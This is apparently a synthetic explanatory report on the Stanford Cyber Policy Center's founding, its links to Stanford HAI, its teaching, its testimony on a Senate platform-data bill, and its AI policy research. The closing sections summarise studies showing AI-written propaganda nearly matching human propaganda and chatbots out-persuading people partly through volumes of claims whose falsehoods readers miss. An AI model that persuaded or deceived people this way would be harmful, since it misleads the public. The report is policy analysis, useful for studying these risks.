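# The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's influence on policy and its ties to Stanford HAI

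## The center's founding, its ties to Stanford HAI and its master's track, from 2019

The Stanford Cyber Policy Center was a research center on technology and public policy within Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies (FSI). Its scholars worked on cybersecurity, disinformation, election security and the regulation of online services. The center's archive notice gives its dates as June 2019 to September 2025. Its work then passed to the Tech Impact and Policy Center, which has a broader scope. The center did research and taught, but its founders also wanted it to change what governments and technology companies did, and its record should be judged by that aim.

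### Launch, programs and money

Two professors founded and directed the center together: Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School and Dan Boneh, a computer security specialist in the School of Engineering. They opened it on June 6, 2019 with a day of public panels. According to the program of the event, *Securing Our Cyber Future* (2019), the morning went to the center's first white paper, *Securing American Elections*. Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election was the occasion for the paper, which made 45 recommendations for protecting the election of 2020. In the afternoon the leaders of four programs discussed their agendas:

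- The Stanford Internet Observatory, under Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, studied the abuse of online services, above all social media.
- The Program on Democracy and the Internet, under Persily and the political scientists Rob Reich and Francis Fukuyama, studied how digital technology affects democracy.
- The Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, under Andrew Grotto, a former White House cybersecurity official, covered international competition over technology and housed DigiChina, a project on China's digital policy.
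- The Global Digital Policy Incubator, under Eileen Donahoe and Larry Diamond, worked on norms and laws that would protect human rights online.

Two more had joined by June 2021, when the center published a look-back, *The Cyber Policy Center Turns Two* (2021):

- The Program on Platform Regulation, under Daphne Keller, examined laws on platforms (large online services, such as Facebook or YouTube, that carry their users' content) and what those laws do to users' rights.
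- The Social Media Lab, under the communication scholar Jeff Hancock, studied the psychology of social media, including how people deceive each other there.

Hancock had founded the lab in 2015, before the center existed. In February 2023 he replaced Boneh as co-director of the center, as the center reported in *Jeff Hancock Named Co-Director of the Cyber Policy Center* (2023). A later menu on the center's website lists five programs, including two new ones on emerging technologies and political polarization, but not the Internet Observatory, which ended in 2024.

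In July 2019 Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the foundation of the founder of craigslist, announced a gift of $5 million for the center's Internet Observatory to recruit nearly a dozen people. The center's first executive director, Kelly Born, came from the Hewlett Foundation, where she had helped lead a program on American democracy. By 2021 the center listed 14 supporters. Three were federal bodies, the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The private supporters included the Charles Koch Foundation, the Ford Foundation, Omidyar Network, the technology services firm Cognizant and the venture capital firm Felicis Ventures. Two others were parts of Stanford, its ethics center and its AI institute. The center did not state the amounts or purposes of their support.

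Sometime before Hancock's appointment, Stanford Law School, Persily's own school, announced that the center was now a joint initiative with FSI. The law school said that the pandemic had delayed building up the center and that its additional support would help the center move forward. Persily expected the arrangement to bring the law faculty who work on technology fully into the center and to attract more law students.

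### Two institutes with overlapping subjects

The AI institute among the supporters was the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, or Stanford HAI. It is a separate and much broader body that draws on the whole university, from medicine and engineering to law and philosophy, to advance AI research, education, policy and practice. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the philosopher John Etchemendy, a former Stanford provost, directed HAI together in the Cyber Policy Center's early years. HAI's own policy staff writes briefs and white papers, holds workshops and answers governments' requests for comment.

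The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's work overlapped with HAI's from the start, although the center nominally covered security, elections and online speech while HAI covered AI. DigiChina followed China's AI policy as well as its internet law, and the center listed artificial intelligence among its program areas when it announced Born's appointment. By 2023 Hancock was naming ChatGPT among the topics to which the center could contribute. The two bodies don't seem to have formally divided the subjects between them, and people moved easily from one to the other.

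Marietje Schaake's two appointments are the clearest example of the center's ties to HAI. In 2019, FSI and HAI announced that Schaake, a Dutch politician about to leave the European Parliament after ten years of work on trade, foreign affairs and technology, would take a post at each. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center made her its first international policy director, responsible for producing policy recommendations for governments and industry, representing the center to both and to nongovernmental organizations, teaching, and bringing foreign leaders to Stanford. HAI made her its first international policy fellow, a narrower role in which she would help its faculty turn research into usable recommendations and support its partnerships with AI leaders in different sectors. She kept both affiliations for years while taking on advisory roles at the United Nations and in Europe.

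Credit for Marietje Schaake's work is awkward to divide between the center and HAI. HAI's profile page, *Marietje Schaake*, lists publications on European AI regulation that HAI issued while she was also a director at the center. It also lists a series of briefs she produced with Rob Reich on technology and the 2020 US election, one of the center's main subjects.

Reich also held roles at both institutions. In 2019 he was an associate director of HAI and spoke for the institute when it announced Schaake's fellowship. At the center, he took part in the launch and helped lead the Program on Democracy and the Internet with Fukuyama, who later appeared in HAI's documents as a faculty affiliate, a looser tie than Reich's. Michael Sellitto, HAI's deputy director, sat on the launch panel about Grotto's program.

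### A joint proposal and what became of it

The most substantial document on which people from both bodies worked is a white paper of May 2022. Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, in *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, proposed that the United States and its allies found a Multilateral AI Research Institute. The paper has eight principal authors:

| Author | Post in May 2022 |
|---|---|
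| Daniel Zhang | Policy research manager, HAI |
| Christie Lawrence | Graduate student at Stanford Law School and the Harvard Kennedy School |
| Michael Sellitto | Deputy director, HAI |
| Russell Wald | Director of policy, HAI |
| Marietje Schaake | International policy director at the center; international policy fellow, HAI |
| Daniel E. Ho | Law professor; associate director, HAI |
| Russ Altman | Bioengineering professor; associate director, HAI |
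| Andrew Grotto | Fellow at the center; research fellow at the Hoover Institution |

Two of the paper's eight authors held posts at the center, and one of them also held a post at HAI. HAI published the paper under its own name, so it is better described as an HAI paper than as a joint publication.

Zhang and colleagues first argued that countries could avoid duplicate spending by pooling the computing power, varied data and scarce specialists that advanced AI research needs. They also wanted democracies to show that technology built around privacy and accountability could be as powerful and profitable as technology without them. As evidence for the benefits of collaboration, they cited an analysis by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center at Georgetown University. It found that among publications from 2010 to 2019, international papers were more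 often highly cited in their field, and papers with authors from four or more countries were highly cited most often. This correlation is weak support for a new institute, since strong researchers may find foreign partners more easily.

The proposed institute would be based at an American university, run its own laboratory and host visiting researchers. The National Science Foundation would provide its core support through a cooperative agreement, a form of federal funding in which the agency stays involved in the work, and would coordinate with the State Department. Member governments would share the cost and negotiate a founding agreement on governance, values, research security and the research agenda.

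The idea came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, which had recommended such an institute in its final report of March 2021 and asked Congress to authorize and fund it. Lawrence had worked on that recommendation while on the commission's staff. The Stanford authors added a blueprint for the institute.

There is no sign that any government has founded an institute based on the white paper. The nearest later proposal is a 2024 Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, which as introduced had a section requiring support for AI research collaborations with other countries. A version of the bill cleared the Senate commerce committee that year, and four senators reintroduced the act in February 2026, as MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reported. Supporting collaborations is a much looser commitment than founding an institute,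 though, and nothing connects the section to the white paper. The commission's report, which came first and had official standing, is at least as likely a source.

### Boot camps for congressional staff

The center and HAI trained congressional staff together at least once, in late August 2019, when they co-sponsored a three-day Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Boot Camp with the Hoover Institution, a policy research institution at Stanford. In *Senior Congressional Staff Visit Stanford* (2019), the center called it the first major event since its launch. Grotto led the boot camp with Herbert Lin, a cybersecurity scholar, and Li and Etchemendy provided the AI part of the program. Stamos had the staffers try to break into webcams. In another exercise, they played the managers of a hospital under a ransomware attack and had to decide whether to pay. One participant who opposed paying as a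 matter of policy ended up in favor of it during the exercise.

HAI ran the later boot camps. In August 2022 it brought 25 staffers to campus for an event that Stanford HAI's *HAI Policy Boot Camp* (2022) described as the first Stanford congressional boot camp solely about AI. The center's scholars spoke at the event. Its booklet, *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), lists Grotto and Riana Pfefferkorn of the Internet Observatory on disinformation and deepfakes, and Graham Webster of DigiChina on competition with China. HAI was still running the program in August 2026.

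Sources differ on the origins of the boot camps. The 2022 booklet dates Stanford's congressional boot camps to 2014, five years before the center opened, and a photo caption in it attributes the 2019 camp to Hoover. Stanford HAI (2023) dated the launch of its boot camp to 2019 and counted 76 participants since then. According to Wald in the same article, one person from the 2019 group had since joined President Biden's cabinet. This is some evidence about who attends, but none about how participants used what they learned.

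Apart from the boot camp and a contribution of unknown size, the center and HAI were linked through individuals. The two bodies did act together to hire Schaake, but there is no record of HAI having an institutional partnership with the center like the Law School's, which involved a public agreement, joint ownership and promised support.

### The master's track in cyber policy

Teaching was a slower route to influence. FSI runs a two-year degree, the Ford Dorsey Master's in International Policy, which offers Cyber Policy and Security as one of its four specializations. Stanford established the degree in 1982, long before the center. Kelly Born held a Stanford master's in international policy before she became the center's executive director.

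Stanford University's *MIP Student Handbook* (2025) requires students who entered in autumn 2025 to complete 80 units: 27 from core courses in subjects such as research methods and the global economy, 20 from the specialization, 24 from free electives and 9 from a final project. Cyber students take two required courses in their first year, Hack Lab (an introduction to cybersecurity) and Fundamentals of Cyber Policy and Security. At least three approved electives make up the rest of the specialization. Stamos was already teaching a course called Hack Lab in 2019, to show students without a computer science background how common attacks work.

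The capstone project is the Policy Change Studio. For two quarters in the second year, small teams work for an outside client in government, industry or the nonprofit sector. They define a problem, propose a solution the client could realistically carry out, and usually travel to the place concerned, with funding for five full days of fieldwork.

Fukuyama directs the whole degree. Grotto was the center's specialist in the track's subject, through both his program and his years in the White House. But the handbook lists leaders only for the degree, with no head for each specialization, so it does not show how far he shaped this one.

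Classes are small. FSI's Melissa Morgan reported 28 graduates in the class of 2025 and 33 students in the class of 2028, the largest intake so far. FSI's *Meet the Ford Dorsey Master's in International Policy Class of 2026* lists 24 students, and the equivalent page for the class of 2027 lists 22. These figures cover all four specializations, so the cyber track must be much smaller.

It is unclear who guides the track now. In November 2026, more than a year after the Cyber Policy Center closed, the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Cyber Policy and Security* page still listed it as one of two guiding bodies. The other, the institute's Center for International Security and Cooperation, is still operating. The page does not mention the Tech Impact and Policy Center. Students who enter in autumn 2027 or later will choose a redesigned track called AI, Cyber, and Tech Policy.

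The Freeman Spogli Institute's *MIP News & Events* page profiles two cyber graduates of 2026. One was joining the policy team at Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and the other was going to work on digital infrastructure in Nairobi. An earlier profile from the institute features a 2022 cyber graduate who was joining a financial technology firm. Morgan's account of the class of 2025 includes diplomats, army officers and an analyst's job at Lockheed Martin, but does not separate the cyber students from the others.

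The institute chose to feature these three people, and their careers cannot show how many graduates enter government or whether the track had much to do with where they went. Several of the degree's students were civil servants or diplomats before they arrived. Georgetown's McCourt School of Public Policy surveys each class six months after graduation, and its *Employment Outcomes* puts 43% of the 2024 graduates in the public sector, 28% in the private sector and 26% in nonprofits. No comparable figures for the Stanford degree appear to be public, so the track's effect on policy through its graduates is unknown.

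### What counts as policy influence

Policy influence here means a traceable effect on a bill, a law, an official code or a company's conduct. An idea can progress toward such an effect without achieving it, so it helps to distinguish four stages.

1. Heard: officials or companies listened to a scholar, for instance at a hearing, in a private briefing or at a boot camp.
2. Written into a proposal: a bill or an official draft contains the idea, and something ties it to the scholar, such as a sponsor's acknowledgment, a part in the drafting or matching language.
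3. Adopted: a legislature passed the measure, an official body approved it or a company committed itself to it.
4. In force: the rule now binds someone, or the company is doing what it promised.

The boot camps reached the first stage. The 2022 white paper got no further, because the commission had already proposed the same idea to Congress and no later bill can be traced to the Stanford version. Each of the 45 election recommendations from 2019 would need separate checking, since their number doesn't show how anyone responded to them. Work counts toward the center's record only if the person who did it held a position there at the time. If that person also worked for HAI, as Schaake did, the center shares the credit with HAI.

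## Testimony to lawmakers and the campaign for access to platform data, 2019 to 2026

Testifying to Congress is only the first stage of policy influence, being heard. One idea that the Cyber Policy Center's scholars took to the Senate went further: a law that would make platforms share data with independent researchers. Nathaniel Persily, the center's co-director, drafted such a law, and senators have introduced a version of it in three successive Congresses. Three statements to the Senate set out the case for it and the difficulties:

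- October 2021, on social media and domestic extremism: Persily (2021), in *Testimony of Professor Nathaniel Persily*, asked the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs for a law opening large platforms' data to outside researchers.
- May 2022, on platform transparency: Persily (2022), in *Testimony of Professor Nathaniel Persily*, urged a Judiciary subcommittee to support the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (PATA), which resembled his own draft.
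- May 2022, at the same hearing: Keller (2022), in *Statement of Daphne Keller*, supported a transparency law but asked for stronger limits on it. Keller ran the center's Program on Platform Regulation.

Both scholars noted that they gave their affiliation for identification only, so the positions were their own rather than the center's.

### Social Science One

Persily had first tried to get the data by agreement. In 2018, a year before the center opened, he co-founded Social Science One, through which Facebook was to supply data to academics. Foundations funded the project, and the Social Science Research Council vetted the researchers and their proposals without Facebook's involvement. The project produced a very large dataset, which nearly 100 researchers had analyzed by 2022. The dataset covered web links that users had shared publicly at least 100 times and showed roughly which age,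 gender and regional groups had seen or engaged with each link.

The founders had hoped for much richer data, and privacy was the main obstacle. The project began amid the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic had passed data on Facebook users to a political consulting firm. Within weeks the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, complained to American and European regulators that the research violated users' privacy. The dataset contained no records of individuals, but Facebook still added statistical noise, random errors meant to keep anyone from working out what a particular person had seen. Persily considered this legally unnecessary but accepted that the concerns were sincere.

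After Persily resigned as co-chair, Facebook's data scientists discovered that the data also left out about a third of the US population. The missing users were those to whom Facebook had not assigned a political leaning, so they probably included many moderates. Facebook corrected the error within a month, but some researchers had already published papers based on the faulty data.

Persily concluded that companies would always see more drawbacks than benefits in sharing data until a law pushed them to do it. This is a broad conclusion to base on one project with one company, and he acknowledged that Twitter had been more open with academics. Still, Social Science One delivered much less than its founders wanted, even though it had independent funding, independent vetting and a company that had agreed to take part.

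### The 2021 testimony and Persily's draft bill

When Persily testified in October 2021, the whistleblower Frances Haugen had just released thousands of pages of Facebook's internal documents. Persily told the senators that outsiders knew there was a lot of harmful content online but not how often people saw it. This matters because a small minority seems to account for most of the problem. He cited Nir Grinberg and colleagues, who studied fake news on Twitter during the 2016 election and found that exposure was concentrated in 1% of the population and sharing in 0.1%. A random sample may miss these people, while the platforms can see all of them.

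Outsiders also could not tell whether algorithms pushed people toward extremist material or people went looking for it. Persily pointed out that the same kinds of content spread on WhatsApp, which had no ranking algorithm or advertising. This suggests that rules aimed at algorithms would miss part of the problem. He thought requiring disclosure might be the constitutionally safest form of regulation, since the First Amendment prevents Congress from banning most hate speech and disinformation.

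A second failure of voluntary access had strengthened his view. That summer Facebook had suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who collected political ads through a browser plug-in that volunteers installed. Facebook cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but the FTC then wrote that the settlement did not prevent the research.

With his testimony, Persily submitted a complete draft bill, the Platform Transparency and Accountability Act, dated September 28, 2021. Under the bill, companies would not choose the researchers, who would have access to the same data as the company's own analysts and would work in a secure environment that the company ran and monitored.

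In December 2021 Senator Chris Coons of Delaware and colleagues released a discussion draft of PATA, whose name swaps two words in the title of Persily's draft. Coons introduced the bill a year later with another Democrat and two Republicans. The U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2022) shares a good deal of text with Persily's draft. Both open with the same statement of purpose, "To support research about the impact of digital communication platforms on society". Both use the same three central terms (qualified researcher, qualified research project, and qualified data and information), and their passages on court orders and penalties are nearly identical. Persily's text came first, although he and Senate staff may already have been exchanging drafts. Either way, the match is close enough to place his work at the second stage of influence, in which an idea is written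 into a proposal.

### How PATA would work

The 2022 bill applies to platforms with at least 50 million monthly users in the United States. It would give researchers access in six steps:

1. Application: researchers at American universities or nonprofits apply to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which judges scientific merit. A project must study activity on a platform, serve the public interest and have no commercial purpose. An ethics board must approve it unless it is exempt.
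2. Choice of data: the NSF, in consultation with the FTC, decides which data the project needs and whether the platform can reasonably supply them. Private messages, biometric information and precise locations are off limits.
3. Safeguards: the FTC reviews the privacy and security risks and sets conditions. These may include encryption, formats that prevent researchers from identifying anyone, and a log of every keystroke. The FTC can also make the platform provide a secure physical or virtual workspace.
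4. Appeal: the platform may contest an approval on the grounds that it cannot provide the data, that access would create serious security or privacy weaknesses, or that the safeguards are inadequate. The courts cannot review the agencies' decision on whether a project qualifies.
5. Access: the platform must provide the data on the FTC's terms. It may cut a researcher off only if it reasonably believes that the researcher is breaking the safeguards, and the FTC then reviews that decision.
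6. Publication: the FTC checks the researcher's analysis for personal information and trade secrets before it appears.

The FTC would treat a platform's refusal as an unfair or deceptive business practice. It could seek a court order and a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, in addition to other federal penalties. Researchers or their institutions could also sue for access.

A platform that refused to share data could also lose some of its protection under Section 230, the 1996 law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. This would happen only if a final order had found that the platform withheld data and if the withholding had contributed directly and substantially to the harm at issue in a lawsuit. The clause cites the wrong section of the bill for the duty to share data, probably an error left over from the discussion draft.

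The bill departs from Persily's draft in several ways:

| | Persily's draft, 2021 | U.S. Senate bill, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms covered | Over 40 million monthly US users, a figure chosen to include TikTok | At least 50 million |
| Vetting | A new FTC division, which could delegate to the NSF | NSF for merit, FTC for privacy |
| Eligible researchers | Universities only | Universities and nonprofits |
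| Check before publication | Platform and FTC division | FTC |
| Legal immunity for vetted researchers | Yes, if they follow the rules | None |
| Penalty for refusal | Court order and up to $10,000 per violation | The same, plus suits by researchers and possible loss of Section 230 protection |
| Automated collection of public data (scraping) | Immunity for university researchers | Immunity for researchers and journalists who meet certain conditions |
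| Regular public reports | None | Popular posts, advertising, algorithms and content moderation |

The public reports are the largest addition. Platforms would have to maintain a searchable collection of posts that are widely seen or come from major accounts, along with a library of all advertisements. Persily had called for public reporting in his testimony but left it out of his draft.

Persily cannot take sole credit for the scraping provision either. Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University told senators that PATA incorporated a modified version of the institute's proposal (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*). The provision explicitly covers browser plug-ins like the one at New York University. But it protects researchers only from lawsuits and prosecution, so Facebook could presumably still suspend their accounts.

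### The May 2022 hearing

PATA was still a discussion draft when Coons's subcommittee held its hearing. Persily argued that platforms would behave better once they knew outsiders could check on them, and that lawmakers needed the data before they could regulate anything else sensibly. He expected the idea to appeal to both parties, since the same data could reveal either the spread of extremism or political bias in moderation.

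Keller agreed that transparency was essential and thought even an imperfect first law might be better than none, but she spent most of her statement on what could go wrong. She had worked on transparency reports at Google and advised smaller platforms on theirs.

Privacy was the hardest problem. Removing names does not reliably hide people. Researchers had identified individuals in supposedly anonymous viewing records that Netflix released. A privately shared post may also discuss a named person's cancer. But researchers cannot check whether platforms remove posts fairly without seeing the removed posts. Keller wanted Congress to set the direction on such tradeoffs rather than leave them all to an agency. She also worried that police might obtain data through researchers without the warrant they would otherwise need.

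She also warned that a reporting duty Facebook could easily afford might seriously harm a competitor. Facebook reported spending $3.7 billion a year on safety and security, almost as much as Snap's annual revenue. And she opposed linking the duty to Section 230. If a platform made a mistake in its reports about consumer reviews, for example, restaurants might be able to sue it over what customers had written. Platforms afraid of such lawsuits would then delete lawful posts, which would hurt ordinary users.

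Persily replied in a footnote to his own testimony that he agreed with most of her points and that amendments could satisfy all of them. He particularly endorsed limiting the duties to the largest platforms, by which he meant those of Meta, Google, TikTok and Twitter.

Jim Harper of the American Enterprise Institute opposed the bill itself. His main argument, in *Privacy and Other Challenges for Mandated Internet Platform Disclosure* (2022), was that personal data is a form of property. He argued that users give it to a platform under a contract that limits who else may see it, and that a government order to share it overrides their choice, however secure the sharing is. He compared this to the fire department putting cameras in people's homes. The best reply is Persily's point that the companies already collect and analyze the data, so the question is whether they alone should learn from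 it. This does not fully answer Harper, because users agreed to let the company use their data, not researchers. Persily's reply is more persuasive for statistics about large groups than for individual posts.

Harper also objected that the draft gave legal immunity to both platforms and researchers, which could leave users without a remedy if the FTC's safeguards failed. The bill that Coons introduced in December 2022 kept immunity for platforms that comply, but dropped it for vetted researchers and made them liable even for negligent violations.

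Harper's third complaint was that the draft set no limits on research topics, so a future administration could approve studies of churchgoers' affairs or gay political organizing. The requirement that projects serve the public interest is a weak safeguard, since the same administration would decide what the public interest is. Harper preferred to rely on public pressure and to amend the federal computer crime law that puts researchers who scrape data at legal risk. The experience of Social Science One counts against relying on public pressure, but not against amending the law.

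The December 2022 bill also addressed some of Keller's concerns. It barred government bodies from seeking the data from researchers, and it let the FTC adjust the public reporting duties to a platform's size. It kept the Section 230 penalty but made it narrower than in the draft Harper had described, where withholding data needed only to be a "significant contributor" to the harm. The 2023 version seems to have removed the penalty, judging by how its later sections are renumbered. Keller may have contributed to these changes, but Harper had raised some of the same problems, and the bills do not show whose advice the drafters followed.

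### Is PATA constitutional?

In 2024 the *Harvard Law Review* published an unsigned article, *U.S. Senate Introduces Mandatory Reporting and Disclosure Law for Social Media Platforms*, arguing that PATA probably violates the First Amendment. It relies mainly on *Washington Post v. McManus*, a 2019 case in which a federal appeals court ruled against a Maryland law that required websites to publish details of online political ads and let the state inspect their records. The court held that the law compelled speech, singled out political speech and involved the government in editorial decisions. Keller had warned the Senate about the same case in 2022.

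According to the article, PATA goes further than Maryland did, because it would make platforms explain how they rank, recommend and remove posts, which are editorial choices. The government would also decide who counts as a researcher and which projects qualify, without court review. An administration could therefore approve a friendly group's investigation of a platform and use the findings to press the company to remove speech that officials disliked.

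The best reply is that PATA covers all advertising and so lacks the feature that most damaged Maryland's law, which singled out political advertising. The *Harvard Law Review* article concedes that PATA's disclosure rules look content-neutral, which might lead courts to judge them less strictly. The article also warns that nothing would stop researchers from voluntarily giving data to the government, but the 2022 bill forbids them to disclose it to a third party for any reason. Tech Policy Press' *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act Reintroduced in Senate* reports that Coons reintroduced the bill in 2023 with only minor changes.

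The objection is strongest against the public reports on algorithms and moderation. Under the 2022 bill, if a court strikes down one provision, the rest survives, so researchers could keep their access to data even if the reporting requirement were struck down. The article appeared before the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Moody v. NetChoice*, on state laws regulating platforms, so its forecast needs rechecking against that decision. The article proposes instead that companies develop industry standards in partnership with the government, which is hard to reconcile with its own statement that platforms "cannot and should not regulate themselves without oversight".

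### PATA's status and Europe's rule

PATA has not become law. The 2022 version died at the end of that Congress. Coons reintroduced it in June 2023 with three Republican and two Democratic cosponsors (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons, colleagues introduce legislation to increase transparency around social media platforms*, 2023), but that version failed too. The current version, the U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2025), dates from December 1, 2025, and its only sponsors are Coons and the Republican Bill Cassidy. It went to the Commerce Committee, and there is no sign of a vote since. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

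*Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (2026), from the Office of Senator Chris Coons, lists nine organizations that endorse the bill. They include Mozilla and the American Psychological Association but no Stanford body. Persily's idea has been a proposal for five years and has not reached the third stage, adoption.

The European Union moved faster. In April 2022, its negotiators agreed on the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give vetted researchers data relevant to the "systemic risks" the platforms pose. Under the drafts, as Keller described them, regulators would approve researchers rather than individual projects, so the main check on a later request would be an objection from the platform. PATA would review every project in advance, which would protect privacy better but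 probably be slower. European regulators can also demand internal data for themselves, a power Keller did not want an American transparency law to grant.

In his 2022 testimony, Persily used the European rule to press the senators, telling them that Europe would act if the United States did not. Keller, who also testified that year, recommended that American law broadly align with the rule so that companies would face consistent duties and the public would get more useful information. Their testimony shows that European law influenced their advice to Congress. Neither claimed to have helped write the rule, and nothing in their testimony indicates that they influenced it.

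### Keller's return to the Senate

Keller testified again on March 18, 2026, when the Senate Commerce Committee marked the 30th anniversary of Section 230. The Cyber Policy Center had closed six months earlier, and she appeared as director of platform regulation at Stanford Law School's Program in Law, Science & Technology, so this testimony is not part of the center's record.

Keller's position was consistent with her earlier warning. In Lima-Strong's transcript, she calls Section 230 neither sacrosanct nor well written, but says she has seen no better alternative. Without it, she argued, platforms would delete lawful posts to avoid lawsuits, and litigation costs would ruin small companies but not the largest ones. She recommended federal privacy law and measures to give users more control over what they see. Farid Johnson, testifying beside her, also opposed repeal, but suggested that if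 Congress did amend Section 230, it should protect only platforms that meet transparency, privacy and interoperability requirements. That would tie immunity to transparency, which Keller had advised against in 2022.

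## Advice on AI policy with CSET, OpenAI, the UN and the EU, 2022 to 2026

PATA needed an act of Congress, but the center did most of its work on AI policy through research with CSET and technology companies, an investigation of a huge public dataset that developers used to train image generators, and Marietje Schaake's positions at the United Nations and the European Union. The investigation had the clearest effect, leading a nonprofit to withdraw and clean the dataset.

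### The 2023 report with OpenAI

In October 2021 the Stanford Internet Observatory, CSET and OpenAI held a two-day workshop where 30 experts on disinformation, machine learning and policy discussed how language models, the kind of AI that writes text, might help propagandists. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) grew out of the workshop and was published in January 2023. Two of its six authors had worked on it at OpenAI, three at CSET and one, Renée DiResta, at the Observatory. Josh Goldstein, the lead author, had begun the project as a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford before moving to CSET.

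The report concerns influence operations, which it defines as covert or deceptive efforts to influence the opinions of a target audience. The message itself may be true. The authors expected language models to change these campaigns in three respects:

- Actors: cheap text would attract more propagandists and give an advantage to firms that run automated campaigns for hire.
- Behavior: campaigns would grow, and costly tactics such as personalized messages would become cheaper. New tactics might also appear, such as chatbots that work on one person at a time.
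- Content: propagandists could write convincingly for a culture they did not know well. They could also word every post differently. Investigators often discover campaigns because many accounts paste the same text, so this would remove a useful clue.

The authors then worked backward from what a propagandist needs. Each need offers a point at which someone could intervene:

| What the propagandist needs | Stage of intervention | Examples of measures |
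|---|---|---|
| A model that writes realistic text | Design and construction | Developers build models that are more sensitive to facts; governments control access to AI hardware |
| Reliable access to the model | Access | AI companies restrict use more strictly; developers agree on norms for releasing models |
| A way to distribute the text | Dissemination | Platforms and AI companies identify AI text together; platforms demand proof that a user is a person |
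| An audience that the text can sway | Belief formation | Institutions teach media literacy; developers offer AI tools that help readers |

Goldstein and colleagues did not endorse any of these measures. They wrote that none would be enough alone and that some might be unworkable or do more harm than good.

The report listed the arrival of easy-to-use writing tools as an open question, but OpenAI had released ChatGPT about six weeks before publication. The report's prediction about scale has held up in at least one case. *Generative propaganda* (2025) compared a state-backed propaganda site's output before and after it adopted AI, and found evidence that the tools increased both the number of articles and the range of topics.

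Writing the report with OpenAI gave the Observatory colleagues who knew the technology from the inside and could take ideas back to a company able to act on them, but the Observatory gave up some independence. The authors warned that their backgrounds might bias them, since several worked for AI developers. Still, the report includes possible government limits on hardware and data collection that would have constrained OpenAI, and it does not read like a company's defense of its product. But because it recommended nothing in particular, OpenAI could co-write it without promising anything. Outside authors would have been freer to tell the company which restrictions to adopt first.

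This also makes the report's influence hard to trace. If OpenAI later tightened its rules against propaganda, the report, the company's own staff or public pressure could have led to the change. The report does show that a leading developer heard the Observatory's scholars, which is the first stage of influence.

### How persuasive AI propaganda was, and is

Goldstein also led an experiment on whether machine-written propaganda persuades people, this time without OpenAI co-authors. Three of his four colleagues, including Alex Stamos, gave the Observatory as their affiliation. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, but they surveyed people in December 2021, so the study tested a much older generation of AI.

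The team took six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably aligned with Iran or Russia. One claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. For each topic, the team gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a sentence or two with the original article's main point, plus three propaganda articles on unrelated topics as examples of style. GPT-3 wrote three new articles per topic, 18 in all.

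The survey covered 8,221 American adults. Each rated the main claims on four topics without reading about them, which provided the baseline. They then read an article on each of the other two topics and rated the main claims on those.

| What respondents had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3 articles, unselected | 43.5% |
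| GPT-3 articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from better-written prompts | 46.4% |
| The best GPT-3 article on each topic, from better-written prompts | 52.7% |

With hardly any help, GPT-3 did almost as well as the human propagandists. With a little editing or selection, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

The last figure in the table may overstate what a propagandist could achieve, because the researchers picked the best articles by looking at how respondents had reacted to them. A propagandist would have to run a similar test first or guess. The experiment also measured agreement right after people read a single article, often on a subject they probably knew little about, so it shows that AI could match existing propaganda but not that either kind changes minds for long. Stanford HAI presented the findings to policymakers in September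 2024 in a brief by Goldstein and colleagues, making this one of the few AI projects where the center did the research and HAI helped circulate it.

AI has since become much more persuasive than this. The best current evidence comes from a paper written outside the center, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In four experiments, 6,923 people held text conversations with an AI or a human persuader. The humans included champion debaters, who chose the policy issues, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. AI still shifted people's views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did on a 100-point scale of agreement. In a separate experiment, people could donate to Save the Children from a £1 bonus. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

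The number of claims the AI made seems to explain much of its advantage. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were poor at noticing which claims were false.

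When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect or any effect on donations. The participants had also agreed to take part in studies and typically spent 14 minutes in conversation, which a propagandist can't count on. Even so, the one-on-one chatbots that the 2023 report presented as a possible new tactic now look like a bigger concern than articles like those in Goldstein's experiment.

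### The workshop on attacks against AI systems

The center's other joint report with CSET covered the security of AI systems. It resulted from a July 2022 workshop that Andrew Grotto's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance held with CSET on adversarial machine learning, the study of how attackers can trick or corrupt such systems. James Dempsey, the program's senior policy adviser, was the report's Stanford author.

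CSET's *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) gives recommendations that most participants supported. Organizations should manage security risks throughout an AI system's life, share information about attacks and try existing cybersecurity procedures on AI. Regulators should clarify how their rules apply. Governments should do more than write standards, for instance by providing test beds or making audits possible. The participants saw no need yet to amend anti-hacking laws.

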